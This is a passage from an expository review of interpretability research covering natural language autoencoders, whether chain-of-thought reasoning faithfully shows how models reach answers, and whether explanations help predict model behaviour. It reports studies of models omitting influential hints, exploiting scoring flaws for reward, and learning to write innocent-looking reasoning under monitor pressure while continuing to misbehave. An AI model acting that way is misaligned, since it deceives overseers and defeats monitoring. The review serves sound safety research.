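Denamganaï tested whether one false claim makes a description harder to match with its activation, using a released NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA described activations from 40 conversations, and another model rewrote each description to make one claim false. In one description, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left everything else the same. Denamganaï then used the reconstructor to match each description with its own activation out of the 40. The matches were correct 95.0% of the time for the original descriptions and 94.9% for those with one false claim, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing.

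So a description that contains an error can still identify its activation almost perfectly. Denamganaï also directly compared the reconstructions from the original description and the version with the error. The original's reconstruction was closer to the real activation in 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the true rate may be no better than chance. When the original was compared with descriptions of other conversations, its reconstruction was closer in all 320 comparisons.

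The geometry explains why the false word costs so little. A reconstruction misses the real activation by about 22° on average. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. Someone who stands 22 km from a town and walks 1.6 km sideways ends up

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

km away, hardly further than before. Descriptions with one false claim did increase the error by an average of 0.06°. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78°, about 30 times as much. The score therefore penalises a true description in different words more than a false one in nearly the same words.

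The experiment shows that the reconstruction score is a poor detector of false claims, but it is much weaker evidence of what people can learn by reading. Denamganaï treats the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor, with the advantages that it trained alongside the verbaliser and that its output is compared with the real activation, which no human monitor sees. He argues that if the reconstructor can't tell the versions apart, a person shouldn't be able to either. This goes further than the experiment allows, because the "true" account in each pair is the NLA's own description, and a person who had read that description would only have to look for the word "trademark" to tell the two apart.

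It also assumes that the original descriptions are true. If the NLA's "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" would replace one error with another, and even a perfect judge should do no better than chance. This is a serious worry because Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the released NLA for the same Qwen model on other texts, and their judge rated 92.6% of its claims as unsupported or contradicted by the text.

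The experiment is also small. It used one NLA, and the direct comparison covered only 35 conversations. All the false claims were about the conversation, because a researcher can check claims of that kind. Denamganaï calls them the easiest case and leaves open whether the reconstructor would do better or worse on claims about what the model intends.

### Useful and mostly unsupported

An NLA can be useful even when it gets most details wrong. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text explained that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gave the singer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is about somebody's real name.

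They therefore scored usefulness and support separately. One judge model saw only the description and answered questions about the text and about what the described model would do next. A second judge model compared each claim in the description with the text. For the four released NLAs they tested, the first judge classified texts correctly 79% to 86% of the time and picked the real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. But the second judge rated more than three-quarters of the claims as unsupported or contradicted for each NLA.

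They also tested whether the descriptions distinguish similar sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, the matching description made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the similar sentence's description did. A few hundred training steps later, it made the correct answer about three to eleven times as probable. A reader can therefore get more specific information from the text than Denamganaï's stand-in did. But in the three models that Lek and colleagues retrained, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as the reconstructions improved.

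They trace part of the trouble to the reward, which depends only on the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation can point in one of four directions, right, left, up or down, with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But right and left cancel out, so their average is zero and the reconstructor has no better guess than before. The expected squared error is

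$$2 - 2\,\|\text{average direction}\| = 2$$

with or without the description. The verbaliser earns nothing for a true and informative statement.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, which it has to remove. If the blurred copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" is enough to identify it as "right", so the verbaliser now earns a reward for that word.

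| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard NLA | Flow-NLA | Score for predicting the model's response: standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

Such claims became rarer on all three models but were still the majority. The score for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask a question fell on two of the three. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and their measure of support can't establish it either. For example, a description of the carrot poem that mentions a rabbit goes beyond the words Claude has read, so a strict judge might call it unsupported, but it may accurately describe the activation.

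### Tests that resemble an audit

Another worry is that an NLA may only summarise the prompt. Denamganaï recounts that Anurin reached roughly this conclusion about the released NLAs. Such a summary wouldn't help an auditor who already has the prompt.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that the examined model couldn't supply when asked. (Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop NLAs, and Bazzani did the work on an Anthropic fellowship.) They gave the small model Qwen3-8B essays, blog posts and extracts from old books, and asked for the writer's native language, the writer's age or the period of the book, using 32 wordings of each question. With almost every wording, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions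 can reveal information Qwen doesn't readily report. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model may need the descriptions less.

They also changed the method so that their NLA reads 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted mixture of earlier activations. Its training ends with a short phase in which a judge model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This version beat the standard one on most of their tests, and more of its claims about the text were accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions had fewer errors mainly because they were vaguer. One description of a music listing began "Music listing involving release or artist context". Every test score rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps, but the scores for dating books and for naming the method behind a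 mathematical answer later fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

Bazzani and Mossing's test of misleading hints comes closest to what Šekrst and Geld want. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen chose the marked answer, it might have followed the hint or made the same mistake anyway. To find out which, they removed the hint and asked again. They then tested whether a judge model could tell the two cases apart from an NLA description. A summary of the prompt isn't enough for this, because the judge has to determine what Qwen would have answered without the hint.

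None of their improvements to the method helped on this test, nor did training beyond the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. For now, an auditor who wants to know whether a hint changed an answer should remove the hint and run the model again.

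## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

To test the hint's influence, the auditor has to suspect it and then run the model again without it. Reading the model's reasoning would be easier. Many language models write out their steps before they answer, and the hint may appear in that text if it influenced the answer. Whether she can rely on the text depends on which of two roles it plays.

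A chain of thought can be work that the model needs to reach its answer. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, calculating each piece from all the text before it, including its own earlier words. The text can therefore store intermediate results, as scratch paper does. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, then adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm. If the model couldn't have found 30 without writing down the 13, the text is part of the calculation.

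Most readers take a chain of thought to be a report of why the model gave its answer, and it can be one. But the text can also help produce the answer without accurately reporting the reasons for it. Suppose a loan application includes a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model writes three paragraphs about the applicant's debts and, having written them, refuses the loan. The paragraphs helped produce the refusal, but the model wrote them because of the note, which they don't mention. A chain of thought can also be accurate without helping to produce the answer, as when a model adds three numbers without needing any text and then accurately describes how it did so.

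### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues say that a chain of thought is a faithful explanation if it meets four conditions. The triangle shows how it could fail each of them:

| Condition | What it requires | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | The model would still answer 30 if the text gave the hypotenuse as 16 |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | The question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies the 32 |
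| Completeness | The text discloses every important cause | The text doesn't mention that the 32 came from the question |
| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards, such as logic | The text adds 5, 12 and 13 and gets 32 |

Completeness requires a record only of the causes that matter, not of every internal calculation. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second statement seems right, since a model that makes a mistake and reports it accurately has still given a faithful account of its reasoning.

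### Hints that the text leaves out

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B even when it was wrong, and accuracy on one set of tasks fell by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned where the stockings lay.

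Most later studies use a more direct hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length doesn't indicate whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

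Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. It also varied with the type of hint, which a single faithfulness figure for each model would hide. Models acknowledged an expert's or user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but acknowledged a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

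The figures also depend on how researchers decide whether a vague phrase counts as an acknowledgement, which they usually do with another program. Young applied three such classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about somebody's opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This may partly explain why Chua and Evans, in another study, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time rather than 39%.

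Some models show their reasoning separately from the final answer. Young counted keywords and found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap could also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

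A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning omits a particular cause of its answer, but not whether the rest of the reasoning is accurate. A good score doesn't prove much either, because the reasoning may mention a hint but not its effect on the answer, and may omit other causes that nobody thought to test.

### Editing the reasoning

Another approach is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this to an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They used four kinds of edit, each aimed at a different way in which the text could mislead:

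| Edit | What it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short after each sentence | The model had settled on its answer before finishing the text | Varied greatly by task |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model ignores what it has written | Varied greatly by task |
| Replace the text with dots | The model benefits from extra computing time and not from the words | Dots didn't improve accuracy |
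| Reword the text | The model hides information in its choice of words | Accuracy hardly changed |

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The 7.2% option was slightly nearer to 6%, although Lanham and colleagues say that the model picks the nearest option in such cases. The answer still followed from the altered text, because a model that ignored its text would have stayed with 7.2%.

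To summarise the results, they calculated a score that is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the text. Four of the eight tasks show the range:

| Task | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
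| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the logic problems, the chain of thought affected many answers but barely improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objected that this conclusion rested on a single family of models. High accuracy also limits how often a model can change its answer. If a model gets 96% of the easy science questions right with reasoning and 96% without it, its answer can change on at most 8% of them, because the two answers can differ only where at least one is wrong.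 The rate of changed answers will therefore be close to zero even if the written reasoning accurately shows how the model reached its answers.

If the answer stays the same after an edit to the written reasoning, the model didn't need the original text, but that text may still describe its reasons correctly. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to check against. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) discusses a further difficulty with planting mistakes in the reasoning. A helpful model that knows the right answer should perhaps ignore the mistake, but the test then counts it as unfaithful. If the answer changes, the text had an effect, though Barez and colleagues warn that a model may behave unpredictably when the edited reasoning is unlike anything it would write.

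### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a finer version of this test on 16 recent models. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and counted how often it reached the original answer, which they call sufficiency. Their overall score is

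$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

so it is high only if most sentences matter and few are enough by themselves. Some of the results, for judging whether a film review is positive or negative and for school mathematics:

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
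| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three groups. In "genuine" reasoning, individual steps matter. In "scaffolding", writing out the reasoning improves accuracy, but no particular step matters. In "decoration", writing out the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, and no particular step matters. They conclude that only models trained on reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, produce "genuine" reasoning.

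The low scores are easier to accept than the conclusion drawn from them. GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about the review "very, very slow", each pointing towards "negative", and deleting any one of them did not change the answer. The model hardly needed all five, but each could still be a true reason for its answer. Deleting one sentence at a time misses the effect of sentences that give the same reason, just as ablating one of two identical neurons misses the effect they share.

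The highest scores look suspicious. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. When o4-mini saw a single sentence of its reasoning, it matched 1.6% of the time. Most likely, it often gave no usable answer. If so, its 88.3% score for necessity may partly measure the same failure. Kimi has a similar problem. It scored 3% when told to label reviews without any reasoning, and 0% with three other wordings of the instruction. Basu and Chakraborty take this as proof that Kimi can't do the task without reasoning, but a model that couldn't do it should still get about half right by guessing.

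The reinforcement learning explanation doesn't fit all their data either. Nemotron-Ultra, which they list among the models without such training, reached 88.7% necessity in mathematics. GPT-OSS-120B, which Young lists as trained by reinforcement learning, reached only 10.9%. Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed how the reasoning version was trained, so they put it in the group without reinforcement learning because of how it behaved. It therefore can't count as evidence for the explanation.

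In another experiment, they wrote reviews with conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models whose reasoning they had classed as decoration, the steps mattered more on these reviews, with necessity between 28% and 35%, compared with 3% to 18% on reviews with a single clue.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted hints and edited texts are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use. Barez and colleagues describe one such pattern, in which a model makes a mistake and corrects it without saying so. For example, it might write that a hypotenuse is 16 cm and, a few lines later, add "the hypotenuse length of 13". The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the steps as written. On hard competition problems, some models made a nonsensical leap and still reached the correct solution. Models have also justified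 contradictory answers when the prompt contained no hint.

These cases show that the problem can occur even when no researcher has tried to cause it. A careful reader can find a silent correction without access to the model, because the numbers don't agree. But the reader learns only that something is missing. The model may have recalled the answer from its training data, calculated it by another route, or written 16 by mistake where it had 13.

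Tracing a model's computation can reveal that it reached its answer by a different route from the one it described. Barez and colleagues give the example of the sum 36 + 59, where Claude described carrying the 1 but its network used two parallel paths. Claude gave that description when asked afterwards, so the example is good evidence about its after-the-fact explanations but weaker evidence about chains of thought, which a model writes before it answers.

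In a second case from the same study by Lindsey and colleagues, the researchers gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, and this led to 4. The tracing suggested that Claude had worked backwards from the 4, choosing 0.8 because 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The derivation therefore omitted the hint and also presented a number chosen to fit the answer as the result of a calculation. This is one example, and it depends on the accuracy of the tracing, but it's the clearest case here of a chain of thought that is false and not just incomplete.

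### Answers that exist before the reasoning

If a model has already settled on an answer before it writes a word, the answer might be readable from its activations at that moment. Cox and colleagues tested this with five small models, of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on questions that have two possible answers. As in the rhyming study, they calculated a direction $w$ as the difference between two average activations. Here the activations came from the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began, and the two groups were questions to which the model would later answer "yes" and "no". They then used $w$ as a probe to predict the answers to new questions. The score below is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. For Google's Gemma 2 9B:

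| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's score before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did best on tasks where written reasoning didn't help, and worst where it helped most. On logical deduction, the other four models' scores were between 0.69 and 0.78. We would expect this pattern if the written reasoning contributes little to the answer on easy questions but contributes substantially on harder ones.

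Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding multiples of $w$ to the activations while the model was reasoning. This flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same length. In one case, the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi. With its activations changed, it wrote that he is a basketball player and then gave the opposite answer. In other cases, the model listed true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

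The experiment shows that intervening inside the network can cause the model to invent reasons. It's weaker evidence that the model had already settled on its answer before writing, because the researchers intervened throughout the text and not only before it began. Their editing tests also suggest that a model can lean towards an answer at the start and still abandon it because of what the text contains. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning about anachronisms, every model changed more than half its answers.

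In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on the activations of three small models to detect whether a hint had changed the answer. Like Bazzani and Mossing, they checked this by also running each question without the hint. They used only cases in which the text didn't mention the hint. A probe applied to the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, a small language model given the whole text. Another probe, applied before the reasoning began, predicted about as well as GPT-5 nano whether the hint would change the answer.

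So the activations contain evidence that is hard to find in the text. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of examples with the same kinds of hint. A stronger reader than GPT-5 nano might also find more evidence in the text. In a related experiment, a probe could usually identify the hinted option even when the model had ignored the hint. As with the probe for income in the bank's model, this shows that the information was present but not that the model used it.

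In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to list the features active when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning, then ablated the features common to both. The probability of the answer dropped much more than when they ablated the same number of random features. The overlap between the two lists was a poor predictor of the size of the drop. A large drop is weaker evidence of faithful reasoning than they suggest, because they took both lists at the point where the model gives its answer. Some of the shared features may simply promote that answer, and ablating those would make it less likely whatever the written reasoning said. They also found that the written reasoning didn't always express the features that had a large effect.

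### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have concluded too much from hint tests. A network carries out many computations at once, so any account written as a sequence of words has to leave some out. A text that omits the hint may still be right about everything it includes. They propose calling such a text incomplete and reserving "unfaithful" for one that misrepresents the model's reasoning.

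One study first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. It then tested these texts in other ways. Replacing the text with dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The study also trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least half the texts that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when the model was trained to forget it. By these measures, many texts that had failed the hint test did affect the answer, or drew on knowledge that did.

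Another experiment measured how much of the hint's influence passes through the text. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of refusing a loan. Adding the branch manager's note to the prompt, while keeping the reasoning it wrote without the note, raises this to 50%. Removing the note, but giving the model the reasoning it wrote *with* the note, raises it to 60%. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = 50\% - 20\% = 30 \text{ points}$$

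$$\text{indirect effect} = 60\% - 20\% = 40 \text{ points}$$

Zaman and Srivastava found that when the hint was a professor's opinion, it influenced the answer at least partly through the written reasoning in all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The reasoning therefore contributed to the answer and was not just a justification added after the model had decided.

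But the paragraphs about debts in the loan example would pass this test too. The note influences the model's decision through them, yet a reader would still be wrong about why the model refused. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that such text affects the model's answer, but that doesn't mean it accurately reports how the model reached it.

They also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 texts for each question and estimated the probability that at least one in $k$ mentioned it. With a professor's opinion and 16 attempts, this approached 90% for the model Gemma 3 4B, though it stayed below 50% for the two others. They take the rise as evidence that the model was reasoning about the hint all along and often had no room to say so. However, a rise like this needs no special explanation. If each text has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the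 probability of at least one mention in 16 is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 89\%$$

and an applicant who receives one text still has an 87% chance of not being told. With less obvious hints, such as a label hidden in the formatting, more attempts made almost no difference. Zaman and Srivastava think this pattern counts against random variation, but it's also what we would see if the chance for each text were close to zero.

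Their program for detecting mentions was also unreliable. On a hand-checked sample, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They reran two of their experiments on texts containing no words from the hint, and the conclusions held. They don't report doing this for the repeated attempts, where false alarms would accumulate with more attempts.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out isn't the same as saying something false, and that a low acknowledgement rate doesn't show that everything in the text is made up. But the rate covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a text that omits the hint omits something important. Someone who asks "Why C and not B?" needs to know about the hint more than anything else. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a text needn't record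 every computation, and Zaman and Srivastava say they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Both recommend using several tests together.

### When the model needs the text

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be highly informative despite the results of hint tests, because on difficult tasks the model can't reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps. But a model can copy "C" from a hint without writing anything about it, so hint tests examine the kind of influence that a model least needs to write down.

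This fits most of the evidence. Lanham and colleagues found that the text mattered most in algebra and hardly at all in easy science, and Cox and colleagues' probes were weakest on logical deduction. It also suggests when reading the text is useful. A model probably needs written work to plan a deception over many steps, and a monitor can catch it from some sign of the plan, without a full account of the model's reasons. Baker and colleagues found that chains of thought revealed when models were exploiting flaws in how their work was scored. A prejudice about an applicant's postcode is more like a hint. It can change the decision without any written steps, so the text is especially likely to leave it out.

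The argument also depends on how developers train their models. When Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor approved of, it learned to write innocent-looking text and continued to misbehave. In the study by Chen and colleagues, models that had learned through training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Pfau and colleagues found that suitably trained models could solve some problems only with the help of meaningless dots. The dots didn't help in Lanham and colleagues' experiment, so not every model benefits from them, but Pfau and colleagues' result shows that useful intermediate work doesn't have to be readable.

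### How many researchers rely on the text?

Barez and colleagues wanted to know how often other researchers treat a chain of thought as an account of the model's real reasoning. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. They used GPT-4o to sort the papers into five levels, based on extracts that included the abstract, the conclusion and sentences with words such as "interpretability". The main criterion was whether any of a paper's claims would be false if chains of thought didn't reflect the model's computation.

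GPT-4o classified 21.7% of the papers as containing such a claim. In 18.6% of all papers, the method depended on the claim, for example because the researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its reasoning. In the other 3.1%, an argument about safety or deployment depended on it. The share of papers with such a claim was higher in medicine (14 of 35) and in work on autonomous robots and vehicles (14 of 37), and about average in law and finance (3 of 13).

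The overall figure is probably too high. One of the researchers classified 100 random papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Their labels were within one level of each other for 80 papers, but GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels that the researcher placed lower. If the sample resembled the whole collection, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels. Removing the 10 would leave about 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought inside a method, for instance as a training signal, without explicitly claiming that the text explained the model.

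## Do a model's explanations help anyone predict what it will do?

An explanation that leaves things out can still be useful if it helps a reader predict the model's next decision. Researchers can measure this by comparing how well an observer predicts the model's outputs with and without the explanation. They call the observer's success at predicting them simulatability.

### People as predictors

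Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed two tests. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the original output and works out what would have to change to produce a different one. Later studies mostly supply the altered input and ask the person to predict the output, which is easier to score.

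The first results were poor. For *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues recruited 280 people to predict the behaviour of a network that answered questions about photographs. In the group that had to guess the network's exact answers, people without practice got 21% right. Those who had made 50 practice guesses, and seen the network's real answer after each one, got 51% right on new photographs. They had learned, for instance, that the network was bad at counting and usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?". Heatmaps and displays of the network's confidence made no significant difference, with or without practice. The researchers report in a footnote that when they tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

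Heatmaps did slightly better in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020). Its 64 participants predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, after studying the network's decisions on similar ones. Those who saw heatmaps for the similar photographs were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. But the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the 14 photographs, so somebody who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. The heatmaps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Of the features that participants with heatmaps mentioned, 84% were ones a heatmap can mark, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% for the others. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that this focus may distract people from properties such as lighting, which a heatmap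 can't mark.

In some earlier tests, the explanation gave away the answer. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability next to its scores. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore never tested students on the same cases that the explanations covered. They also measured how well each student did without explanations, and included as many wrong model outputs as right ones so that nobody could succeed just by solving the task. Across five methods, two of 20 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. LIME improved predictions on tables of data by 11 percentage points, and a method that compares each input with a similar known case improved predictions on altered inputs by 9.5 points. Hase and Bansal advise caution because their margins of error were wide.

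They also asked the students to rate whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings didn't predict whether a student would then make the right prediction.

### Eagles, penguins and bacon

A language model's own explanations can imply answers to many other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, we should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into a score:

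$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions on which the model answers as its explanation implies}}{\text{questions to which its explanation implies an answer}}$$

A model that answers "yes" about penguins is wrong, but its precision score rises because precision measures whether answers are consistent with the explanation. Very narrow explanations would score well on precision alone, so the researchers also measured how varied the questions were.

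In one case GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict GPT-4's second answer.

Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, and it wasn't correlated with how plausible people found the explanations. To check that precision would be lower for bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. But they didn't test how well observers could predict the answers without an explanation, and if observers could already guess 80% of them, the explanations didn't help.

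### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supplied the missing comparison, with language models as the observers. They wanted a test that would keep working as models improve, and newer models increasingly resist the hints used in hint tests. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model under study a case, such as a description of a patient, and record its answer and explanation.
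2. Choose a similar case as the counterfactual input.
3. Show a predictor model both cases and the first answer, and ask how the model under study will answer the second case.
4. Ask the predictor again, this time including the explanation.
5. Run the model under study on the second case and score both predictions.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families in January 2026, using five predictor models and 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contained records about matters such as heart disease, income and employees who might resign. Each counterfactual input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two details. Editing records instead can produce impossible ones. When the researchers applied an earlier method to the breast cancer data, it created a patient in her thirties who had reached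 menopause at 40 or later. The seventh dataset contained program-generated dilemmas for self-driving cars.

Predictors that are already usually right have little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.30, a net reduction of 30% in errors. A gain of 0 means the explanations made no difference to accuracy, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

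The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for the four-billion-parameter Gemma. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but not among the commercial ones (35% for GPT-5.2 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5). For the Qwen models, the explanation addressed to the user helped more than the chain of thought, perhaps because the chain of thought was more than five times as long.

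The gains behind these averages varied widely by subject. The gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the driving dilemmas, where every Gemma model's explanations made the predictions worse. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, the gains for two models were 9% and 3%. So explanations may help least with the kind of question an auditor would use to look for prejudice. The income data are more reassuring, since changes in education and occupation were linked to more misleading explanations but changes in race, sex or age were not.

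### The car that swerved

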